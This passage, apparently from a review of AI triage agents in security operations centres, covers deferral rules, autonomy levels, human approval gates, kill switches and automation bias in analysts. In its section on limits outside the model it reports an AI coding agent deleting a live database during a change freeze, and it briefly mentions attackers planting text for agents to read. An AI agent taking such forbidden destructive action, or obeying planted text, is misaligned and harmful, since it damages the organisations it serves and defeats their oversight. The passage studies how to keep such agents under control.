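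*PACT*, a more recent system, applies a similar idea to streams of alerts. It leaves an existing alert screener unchanged and monitors its scores for a shift. When the scores shift, it sends analysts some alerts to label, chosen from those near the threshold and those with high scores. The developers report fewer false alarms with no loss of recall on public data. But a single theft with a very low score would neither shift the scores noticeably nor be selected for labeling.

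### Triggers that ignore confidence

Engineers can also write rules that pass an alert to a person no matter how certain the model is.

For each type of alert, the team lists the searches that an investigation must include. If one of these searches fails, or a server has stopped sending logs, the tool may not close the alert. This rule also helps against attackers who turn off logging.

Another rule covers critical assets, such as the payroll system or the accounts that control all the others. If missing an attack on one of these would cost $30 million, the cost rule sets the threshold at a probability of 1 in a million. Nobody can show that a model's probabilities are accurate at that level, so it is simpler to send every alert about these assets to an analyst.

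Disagreement between detectors is useful only if the detectors are unlike each other. In the experiment by Jalalvand and colleagues, the fixed rule gave the wrong priority to about 40% of the critical alerts it handled on the second dataset. The simulated analyst was never wrong, so at least three of the four classifiers, which had all learned from the same data, must have agreed on each wrong answer. A trained classifier and an anomaly detector, by contrast, would probably disagree about the 20 MB download.

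Unseen software and types of alert that are new to the organisation should have their own rule. AACT, for example, relies heavily on the share of similar past alerts that analysts investigated. If a type of alert is new to a customer, the system sets that customer's share to zero, the same value it gives a type that analysts have seen a thousand times and always closed. AACT also records how recently each type last appeared, which may help the model distinguish the two cases. It would be more dependable to bar the tool from closing any type of alert with fewer than, say, 100 reviewed examples.

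A SOC can also require stronger proof to close an alert than to escalate it, as AIDA does. For the 3 a.m. login, that proof might be a confirmed business trip.

All these rules create work. A monthly software update can make hundreds of harmless programs look new on the same day, so the team has to either approve expected changes in advance or accept a large number of deferrals.

### Checking a sample of closed alerts

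None of these triggers will catch every miss, and analysts who review only escalated alerts won't see the attacks in alerts the tool closed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes a similar gap in fraud detection, where a company may never learn whether a purchase it blocked was fraudulent. In a SOC, the unknown outcomes are instead among the cases the tool let pass.

A tool that learns from the cases it closed itself can also reinforce its mistakes. Barbero and colleagues tested a malware detector that updated itself using its own verdicts as labels. Its performance held steady for most of two years, then fell in the last four months as wrong labels accumulated.

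The remedy is to send a random sample of closed alerts to analysts. If a share m of the closed alerts are attacks, a sample of n alerts contains at least one attack with probability:

1 − (1 − m)^n

For a 95% chance of finding one, n has to be about 3 / m. When the tool closes nearly all alerts, m is roughly the base rate multiplied by the miss rate, which gives these sample sizes:

| Attacks among all alerts | Share of attacks the tool misses | Attacks among closed alerts | Sample needed |
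|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

These figures hold only if the analyst recognises every attack in the sample. A team that checks 20 closed alerts a day reviews 7,300 a year, enough to find a problem that affects about 1 closed alert in 2,400. Random checks can therefore reveal a badly broken tool but not a small weakness.

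Planted attacks are a far more efficient way to estimate a tool's miss rate than random checks. If a team stages 100 attacks and the tool catches them all, its miss rate for such attacks is probably below 3%. But the team can stage only attacks it already knows about, so it still needs random checks for the others.

Sophos samples alerts by type. Its tool, AACT, processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them. Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, with each type making up an equal share. This sample includes types that a simple random sample would almost always miss. In the company's training data, about 1,750 of the 4,002 types together accounted for 0.2% of alerts, so a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about two alerts of these types. Some of these types were badly formatted records. The team then has to weight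 each result by how common its type is, or the rare types will distort the overall rate.

By this method, Turcotte and colleagues calculated that AACT closed 1.36% of the alerts that warranted investigation, or less than one a week per customer. In all but two cases, the same incident also produced another alert that AACT handled correctly. These are Sophos's own figures, and they include only the misses that an analyst recognised.

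### When deferrals exceed the analysts' hours

Suppose two analysts are on duty and each review takes 20 minutes, so together they can handle six cases an hour. If the tool passes them five cases an hour, they can keep up. If an attack raises that to 60 an hour, 162 cases will be waiting after three hours, which is 27 hours of work for the pair.

What happens to the waiting alerts then matters more than the deferral rule. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events, with an analyst who recognises 90% of the attacks. The modelled system acts on any alert that nobody reviews. The last column below gives estimates for a system that closes those alerts instead, under the same assumptions and with the reviewed alerts picked at random.

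| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on | Attacks acted on if unreviewed alerts are closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% | 88.5% |

When analysts can review only 12% of alerts, a tool should not act on the rest by default, which would lock out huge numbers of employees, or close them, which would miss nine attacks in ten. A SOC can instead leave them open and count them. Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision, and treat a rise above the team's limit as a sign of alert fatigue.

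The team also has to choose which alerts to review first. It can rank them by pL / t, the expected loss a review would prevent per minute, where p is the probability of an attack, L is the loss it would cause, and t is the review time in minutes. A five-minute call about a payroll account with a 1% chance of theft and $300,000 at stake is worth $600 a minute. An hour-long review of a test server with a 5% chance of an attack and $10,000 at stake is worth about $8 a minute, although the attack is five times as likely as the theft.

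Methods for learning to defer often leave out limits on each reviewer's workload. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* notes that these methods would send every case to the best analyst on the team, when that person should get only the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) includes workload limits, but tests its method on fraud rather than on attacks.

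Grouping related alerts can save more time than ranking them. In the DeepCASE comparison, 6,725 of the unscored alerts fell into 99 groups, so analysts who checked ten examples from each group would make only 990 checks. Some cases don't need an analyst. When a system that detects fake accounts rejects its own verdict, Barbero and colleagues suggest asking the account's owner to pass a simple test at the next login. A SOC could similarly ask the finance employee to confirm on her phone that the 3 a.m. login was hers.

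A surge in alerts doesn't always mean an attack. At Sophos, the largest surges often came from badly configured rules or from duplicate alerts that a filter had missed. But an attacker can cause a surge on purpose, or study the ranking and choose actions that fall just below the cut-off. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who knows the defender's whole policy, and had the defender choose partly at random which alerts to investigate. If every alert has some chance of review, the attacker can't count on any action going unexamined, but each random review takes time from an alert that ranked higher.

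## How permission to act is divided between tools and people

Some alerts are too urgent to wait in an analyst's queue. If a tool flags a login as made by a thief with an employee's password, it could end the session at once or wait for an analyst's approval. An organisation has to make this choice separately for each kind of action, because wrongly cutting off a hospital's network could harm patients, while doing the same to a laptop inconveniences one person.

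### Reaching a verdict and acting on it

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of an automated system into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Engineers can automate each function to a different degree. For the 3 a.m. login, software might collect and link the logs by itself and recommend ending the session, but leave an analyst to end it.

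Their model uses a ten-level scale for choosing and carrying out an action. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides and acts without involving the person at all.

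The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal in a SOC because it changes what happens when the analyst doesn't respond. If the analyst is busy with another case, a level 5 tool does nothing, while a level 6 tool disables the account.

More recent frameworks for AI agents also separate what a tool is able to do from what it is permitted to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept for it. Under this definition, a better model may justify more autonomy, but somebody still has to grant it.

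*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a level at which an agent can pass part of its authority to other agents. Delegation makes limits harder to enforce. If an agent may isolate ten machines and gives five helpers the same permission, the group could isolate fifty or more unless all of them share one limit.

Closing an alert doesn't fit this division well, because the verdict is also the action, even for a read-only tool.

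### Two scales for security work

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Ghanem adapted the scale by Parasuraman and colleagues. Both number their levels from 0 to 4:

| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | A person acts, perhaps using information from the tool |
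| 1 | The tool scores alerts and recommends steps | The tool proposes, and a person decides and acts |
| 2 | The tool prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions | The tool acts after a person approves each action |
| 3 | The tool does defined tasks alone while analysts supervise | The tool acts within limits set in advance, and a person can stop it and checks a sample |
| 4 | The tool handles most SOC work while people audit it and set policy | The tool acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all |

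Much of the argument about human oversight concerns the difference between levels 2 and 3, or between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. The labels can obscure this difference. For example, Mohsin and colleagues title their level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe analysts on the loop, who step in only for exceptions.

Mohsin and colleagues calculate how much autonomy a task should have from its complexity C, its risk R and the analysts' trust in the tool T, each between 0 and 1:

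A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Trust depends on the tool's explainability, past performance and uncertainty.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the task is risky but fairly simple, with R = 0.9 and C = 0.4. If trust is 0.2, A is 0.48, which puts the task at level 2. If trust rises to 0.9, A becomes 0.94 and the same task moves to level 4. With complete trust, A is 1 no matter how much harm a mistake could do.

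This is a poor rule for severe actions. A tool could earn trust on thousands of common attacks and then receive full control over a factory's machinery, although its record is little help in predicting how it would handle a new attack. The formula also leaves out whether anyone can undo the action.

Ghanem instead sets a maximum level of autonomy for each kind of action and divides the human work among three roles. An operator, such as a night-shift analyst, approves or performs single actions. A supervisor monitors the tool, adjusts its limits within the organisation's policy, checks samples of its work and can stop it. An accountable owner decides which actions the tool may take alone and answers for the results. Ghanem argues that this owner must be independent of the team that builds or runs the models, because that team has an interest in giving the models more freedom.

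In this scheme, some decisions always stay with people, including whether to retrain a model or switch off a security control. People also decide on any change to the tool's limits, because limits that the tool could raise itself would not restrict it in practice.

### Five criteria and six actions

Ghanem uses five criteria to set the maximum level:

- Consequence is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
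- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- Time-criticality compares how long the decision can wait with how long a competent person needs to review it.
- Verifiability is whether something independent of the tool can check its decision.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence the evidence, or whether the action changes the defences themselves.

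An action qualifies for level 4 if it does little harm, can be reversed quickly and automatically, has an independent check and is hard for an attacker to influence. Level 3 suits actions that can't wait for review, if they are reversible or checkable. When there is time for review, an action that is severe or hard to undo is limited to level 2. An action is limited to level 1 if nobody can check the decision independently and the action is either severe or open to manipulation.

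The table applies these criteria to six actions. The first and third are fairly close to Ghanem's own examples, but the other ratings are a matter of judgement.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Urgent? | Independent check? | Can an attacker influence it? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering logs | Low | Nothing to undo | Sometimes | Yes | Somewhat | 4 |
| Closing an alert | High if the attack is real | Only if someone notices | No | Rarely | Yes | 1, or 3 for well-tested types |
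| Isolating a laptop | Low to moderate | Yes, if tested | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3, otherwise 2 |
| Disabling an administrator's account | High | Yes, if another administrator is available | Yes | Partly | Yes | 2 |
| Disconnecting a hospital or plant system | Very high | The connection, but not the harm | Varies | Rarely | Yes | 1 |
| Sending an update to every customer | Very high | Not if machines crash | Usually not | Partly, by testing | Somewhat | 2, or 3 in stages |

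Ghanem's article is conceptual and offers no evidence that organisations using the rule have fewer accidents. It leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high or low. An action can also meet the conditions for two levels at once. Isolating a laptop is urgent and reversible, which allows level 3, but an attacker may have shaped the evidence and there may be no independent check, which points to level 1. Ghanem allows level 3 if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, so reversibility seems to count for more in this case.

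The same conflict affects closing alerts. Ghanem lists triage among the tasks that already justify more autonomy, but the examples at level 4 are adding context to alerts, removing duplicates and ranking them. These all leave the alert open, and closing one is much riskier. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of Sophos claimed that autonomous functions review and close more than half of the cases in the company's managed service. The sampling that Sophos did with AACT suggests one way to justify this, which is to let a tool close only the types of alert it has handled well.

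Researchers also disagree about whether disconnecting a machine, such as a laptop, is reversible. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a SOC system with three tiers of permission. It can gather information freely, but a second AI agent must check its reasoning before it takes a reversible step, such as quarantining a mailbox, and an analyst must approve anything irreversible. *SENTINEL-RL* classes disconnecting a machine as irreversible, while Ghanem would call it reversible if someone had tested the restoration.

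Both can be right, because "isolate" can refer to different actions. Some security software blocks all of a laptop's traffic except its link to the security team, so the team can release the laptop remotely. If the tool switches off the laptop's network port instead, someone may have to reconnect it by hand, and by then an employee may have missed a deadline or lost unsaved work.

Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't depend on who orders it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, while *Separating Capability from Permission* describes it as falling when autonomy rises. The first view is more useful here. A deleted disk is just as hard to recover if an analyst approved the deletion, so approval can't replace a backup.

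The target of an action matters as much as the action itself. Disabling an ordinary account takes one person offline, but disabling the wrong administrator's account could lock out the person about to stop the attack. An attacker might provoke the tool into doing this. Mohsin and colleagues also have their level 2 tool wait for confirmation before it isolates critical servers or privileged accounts.

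Reconnecting a hospital or chemical plant to the network doesn't undo what happened while it was disconnected. Ghanem says such systems need separate treatment because many of their actions are irreversible. A SOC analyst may not know what a machine does, so the people who run it should help decide whether to disconnect it.

### Limits outside the model

An instruction in a language model's prompt is not a dependable limit. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. A snapshot saved the data. The vendor then separated development data from live data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. All of these changes restrict the agent even if it ignores instructions.

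Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, made the same argument to IT-Online. An agent will probably obey a written instruction not to disable privileged accounts without approval, but if that rule matters, the agent shouldn't have permission to disable them without a built-in approval step. If it should never delete servers, the account it runs under shouldn't be able to delete them.

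The approval step also needs protection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway between an agent and the systems it manages. The gateway holds back any action that needs approval and shows a reviewer who requested it, why, and exactly what would change. The approval covers only that action and expires, so an agent allowed to isolate one laptop can't use that approval later to isolate a server. The agent can change a development system freely but needs approval to change a live one, where the gateway blocks all deletions.

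Another limit is the number of machines a tool can affect. Suppose a faulty detector treats a common program as malware on 2,000 laptops. A cap of five isolations an hour would keep 1,995 of them working while someone investigated. But an attacker could use up all five isolations with decoys and then start the real attack, so the tool has to call an analyst when it reaches the cap.

Automatic expiry protects against actions that nobody remembers to reverse. If a tool blocks an internet address for an hour, a customer who was using it gets back in even if nobody reviews the case. An attacker using the address would get back in too, so expiry is safest for small precautions, with a warning to an analyst before the time runs out.

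For each action it proposes, SENTINEL-RL must write a rollback script, a set of commands that would undo the action. It also tries the action on a simulated copy of the network, which could reveal, for example, that the machine it proposes to disconnect is the only one that translates website names into addresses. The researchers measured the system's speed and accuracy but report no tests of either safeguard. The system's trained decision model chooses only among investigative steps, such as checking a firewall, so the published accuracy doesn't show how well it would choose containment actions.

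A halt control stops the tool from taking further actions. The kill switch in SENTINEL-RL returns the system to simple rule-based monitoring in under a minute, according to its developers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also describes an automatic version, called a circuit breaker, which hands the incident to a person after repeated failures or when an action doesn't improve the situation.

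Ghanem argues that the mechanism for halting an AI system has to work from outside it, since an attacker who has compromised the model may also have compromised the checks that rely on the model. The organisation should time the halt in exercises, because one that takes a minute is of limited use if the tool can isolate a thousand machines in ten seconds. Halting the tool also doesn't release the machines it has already isolated.

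### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, that was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

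CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the faulty content that crashed these machines as rules for spotting suspicious behaviour, "separate and distinct" from the product's AI. The outage is still relevant because a security tool with AI has the same kind of access to customers' machines and can receive updates just as quickly.

The cause was a mismatch in a feature that CrowdStrike had added in February 2024 to detect new attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on each machine supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the program never had to read it.

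One of the rules in the July update required a particular value for a twenty-first item. The program tried to read that item, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

Several checks had missed the problem. All twelve automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st position, as the earlier rules had. A separate program checked the new rules before release but assumed that all 21 inputs would be available. The success of earlier releases was also falsely reassuring, because none of them had used the faulty part.

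A staged release would have limited the damage even though the tests missed the fault. In a staged release, a company sends an update to a few machines and checks the results before sending it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 devices would have gone down instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of its main software. Its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that those versions went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty rules reached customers through a separate channel meant for quick responses to new threats.

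CrowdStrike has since started releasing updates through that channel in stages, with a waiting period after each one, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also fixed the mismatch and made the program check the length of the list before reading it.

The outage also shows that rolling back a faulty update doesn't always repair the machines it has already crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which stopped new crashes, but many machines were stuck restarting and needed separate repair. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online.

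The same precautions suit a newly trained detector, which could start blocking an ordinary Windows file on every machine. CrowdStrike lists a sudden rise in false alarms among the faults that a staged release should catch. Staging is less useful against missed attacks, because a detector that overlooks a new attack may appear to work throughout the waiting period. Each stage also delays protection for the remaining customers.

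### Whether to wait for approval

The main argument for letting tools act without approval is that an attacker keeps working while people review the alert. Slankamenac says early detection achieves very little if the response has to wait for someone to approve it. He would let a tool isolate a single laptop or block a known malicious site within seconds when the evidence is clear.

SENTINEL-RL took a median of 6.3 seconds from the first sign of trouble to a finished recommendation, and 60% of that time went into writing an explanation for the analyst. The researchers' summary counts human approval in the 6.3 seconds, but their breakdown ends when the explanation appears. Human approval could take much longer, especially during a surge of alerts.

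How much an approval delay matters depends on how much damage the attack does per minute after the tool detects it. Average figures for breaches are little help in judging this. Mohsin and colleagues cite an IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to discover a breach and another 73 to contain it. Waiting twenty minutes for approval hardly matters over that timescale, but it could matter a great deal if someone is copying payroll files during the wait.

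A calculation shows when it is worthwhile for a tool to act before an analyst reviews an alert. Suppose the alert has probability p of being a real attack. A real attack does d dollars of damage per minute until it is contained, and a wrongful containment costs c dollars per minute until it is reversed. An analyst will reach the case in w minutes whether or not the tool has acted.

If the tool waits, the expected loss is p × d × w. If it acts first, the expected loss is (1 − p) × c × w. Acting first is cheaper when the second figure is smaller, and w cancels out, which leaves:

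act first if p > c / (c + d)

Suppose that wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs $2 a minute in lost work, and that an attack would do $200 of damage a minute. The tool should then disconnect the laptop before a person reviews the case if the chance of an attack is above about 1%. For a hospital system, suppose a wrongful disconnection costs $10,000 a minute and an attack would do $2,000 of damage a minute. The tool should then act before review only if the chance of an attack is above 83%.

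A longer queue doesn't change the answer, because it delays the reversal of mistakes as much as the containment of attacks. But the calculation assumes that containment stops the attack completely and that reversing a mistake ends the harm. This makes it a poor guide for hospitals, where a patient's injury doesn't end when the network comes back.

The first reason to require human approval is that the tool would often be wrong. At a base rate of 1 attack in 1,000 alerts, only 7.6% of the alerts escalated by AIDA, the agent system from the ALERT-BENCH study, would be real attacks. That is still above the 1% threshold for the laptop, so a SOC that followed the formula would let AIDA isolate a laptop each time, and about twelve of every thirteen isolations would be mistakes. With the 2,992 alerts a day in Vectra's survey, that could mean about 35 wrongful isolations a day.

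Few organisations would accept this, even if the arithmetic supported it, because staff would complain and managers would probably switch the tool off. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept 1 or 2% of automatic actions being wrong, though he offers this as an illustration, not a measurement. For AIDA to reach 2% at the same base rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1.2% to about 0.002%. SENTINEL-RL also falls short. Its precision was 91% on eight days of recorded network activity, so about 9% of its attack verdicts were wrong.

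A SOC can get closer to Slankamenac's figure by letting the tool act only on its strongest evidence. SENTINEL-RL, for instance, can't give a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. Limiting the tool in this way would reduce wrongful isolations, but more real attacks would have to wait for an analyst.

Slankamenac warns that attackers can also turn automatic responses against the organisation by planting misleading text where an agent will read it. If a tool disables any account that shows signs of theft, an attacker could also fake those signs on the accounts of the whole security team. An analyst who saw five colleagues' names on a list of accounts to disable would probably hesitate before approving it.

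But approval protects against such mistakes only if the person examines the case. Ghanem argues that approving large numbers of actions one by one makes people careless, and predicts that checking a sample of automatic actions with well-defined limits would catch more errors. He presents this as an untested hypothesis.

### Time limits and quick reversal

A SOC can combine speed with human control by having a tool request approval with a deadline. For example, the tool asks an analyst whether to isolate a laptop and isolates it if nobody answers within three minutes. An analyst who is free can prevent a mistake, and the wait gives an attacker at most three extra minutes.

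ICRAC, a committee of experts that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, objects to this kind of control. Its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* argues against giving a person only a short time to veto an attack, because this leaves no room for doubt and strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The objection is much weaker for isolating a laptop than for launching a missile, because someone can reconnect the laptop afterwards, but it still applies to security actions that nobody can undo.

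Deadlines are also least effective when a SOC is busiest, because analysts will miss most of them and the tool will act on nearly every case without review. A missed deadline should therefore trigger whichever outcome does less harm. For example, the tool could take a laptop offline but leave a hospital system connected and send the request to a more senior person. The tool also needs a cap on how many times it can act after a missed deadline.

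The other approach is to immediately take a small step that is easy to reverse. PCQuest reports that Bugal's examples include stopping a suspicious process from spreading to other systems and preventing a user from opening new sessions while analysts investigate. He accepts that these steps can interrupt legitimate work. He also recommends closely reviewing a newly installed system's decisions during its first 90 to 180 days, which would show how often such interruptions are justified.

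For the 3 a.m. login, the tool could end the session, block new ones for thirty minutes and ask the employee to confirm her identity on her phone. If she is travelling, she confirms and gets back in within a minute or two. If she is asleep, the thief stays out while an analyst tries to reach her, and the analyst has until the block expires to decide whether to disable the account. The tool has to use a phone number that was on record before the login, since the thief may have changed the current one.

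A hospital's clinical and technical staff can agree on similar small steps in advance. For example, they might let the tool block a scanner's internet connection but not its link to the ward. They would first have to check that the scanner doesn't depend on an outside service, and test the restriction when no patient needs the machine.

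## How well people perform as reviewers, and whether machines can replace them

Approval steps, deferral rules and checks on closed alerts depend on a person to catch what the tool misses, but people often miss it too. In a Microsoft experiment, security analysts who saw a wrong verdict of "not malicious" missed the attack almost three times as often as analysts who saw no verdict.

### Why reviewers miss attacks

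Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's suggestions, leads to two kinds of error. An analyst may follow wrong advice, for example by disabling the account of an employee who really is travelling. She may also overlook something because the tool didn't flag it. If an agent's report on the 3 a.m. login gives business travel as the likely explanation, she may close the alert without opening the log entry that shows a new mail-forwarding rule.

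People can also become more confident as their work gets worse. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events, is a separate problem. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, and both are true in a SOC. Suppose an analyst checks 20 closed alerts a day, and 1 in 10,000 of them is an attack. She will see an attack about once every 500 working days, or roughly every two years. A reliable tool makes this worse. According to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Ghanem cites, both experts and novices stop checking automation that is usually right, and training does little to prevent it.

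Alert fatigue comes from the volume of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues define it partly by how much an analyst's accuracy falls during a shift. For example, a fall from 90% of alerts classified correctly at the start to 80% eight hours later is 10 percentage points. But the evidence they cite for such a fall is analysts' impressions and practitioner reports, not measurements.

The last problem is loss of skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder for people. Designers automate the parts they understand well and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets the hardest cases but has less practice, because the machine handles the ordinary ones. As the machine becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, but in more difficult cases.

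In Tier 1 triage, for example, junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by closing thousands of dull alerts. If an agent closes those, the analysts may see only ambiguous alerts and lack the experience that would help them judge them.

### Experiments with security analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best evidence on how analysts respond to wrong advice. Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested the company's own agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI, 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority but saw no verdicts.

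The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. For each analyst, one phishing email had a false verdict of "not malicious" and one harmless email had a false verdict of "malicious", each with a plausible explanation. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of the "malicious" ones were correct.

Of the analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdict, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. The false "malicious" verdict had no clear effect. Of the analysts who saw it, 54% wrongly classified the harmless email as an attack, compared with 48% of the control group.

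Accepting the agent's verdicts was sensible under the experiment's scoring, which gave analysts four points for catching an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Analysts who saw the verdicts cleared 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% in the control group. They raised about 14 fewer false alarms for each extra attack they missed. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is thousands of times as bad, as in the earlier example of a $30 review and a $300,000 loss.

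Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent judges harmless, without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that the experiment supports this, because analysts would mostly agree with the agent and their time is better spent on the other emails. About 88% of the reported emails were harmless, so automatic closure saves considerable time. But it also misses every attack that the agent wrongly clears. In the experiment, analysts who saw the false verdict still caught 54% of these attacks, and the control group caught 83%.

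The experiment has other limits besides Microsoft's interest in the result. It covered one task and used only 25 emails, so it can't show how attention or skill changes over months. The analysts who saw verdicts also received the wrongly cleared email after all the flagged ones, while the control group received its emails in random order. This may explain part of the difference between the groups.

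*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) provides less direct evidence, from a smaller experiment comparing ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 alerts. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% when they could see what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional explanation. Novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report results separately for wrong recommendations, so it's unclear which style best helps an analyst catch the AI's mistakes.

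Roden and Layman describe an experiment on false alarms that used alerts much like the 3 a.m. login. Each of 51 participants judged 50 alerts about accounts that had signed in from two distant cities. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. On average, both groups judged about 75% of alerts correctly. But someone in the second group could have scored 86% by dismissing every alert, so similar accuracy doesn't mean that both groups caught attacks equally well. The task took a median of under 16 minutes, which is too short to reveal much about fatigue.

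The evidence from security is thin. Roden and Layman noted in 2020 that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on analysts, partly because security professionals are hard to recruit. In 2026, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* still described studies of how confidence displays affect analysts' decisions as scant. Some tools for analysts have had user studies only with non-analysts. *ContextBuddy* (2025), for example, tested an aid for investigating alerts on non-experts and left tests with real SOC analysts to future work.

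*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that SOC staff ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger concern than false statements by the models. It suggests comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without AI help, which would fill a gap in the research.

Studies from other fields disagree about how common automation bias is among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing familiar work showed much weaker bias or none. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an automation bias rate of about 7% in a pathology experiment. Bono's analysts were also professionals doing a familiar task, yet the false "not malicious" verdict strongly affected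 them, so expertise alone doesn't reliably prevent automation bias.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged widely, and few resembled work in a security operations center. To compare results across tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

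People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). An organisation could therefore usually have done better by using only the stronger of the two.

The result depended on which was stronger. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns:

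| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people who struggled to spot fake reviews probably couldn't tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, either.

Most tasks required choosing from a fixed set of options, as an analyst does when closing or escalating an alert, and these tasks showed an average loss (g = −0.27). In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

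*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern for generative AI, which includes language models. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The exact figures are less certain than those from 2024 because AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

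Two 2025 papers dispute how much pessimism the 2024 result warrants. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to the design of the experiments. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case, so most participants had little chance to discover when the AI was wrong.

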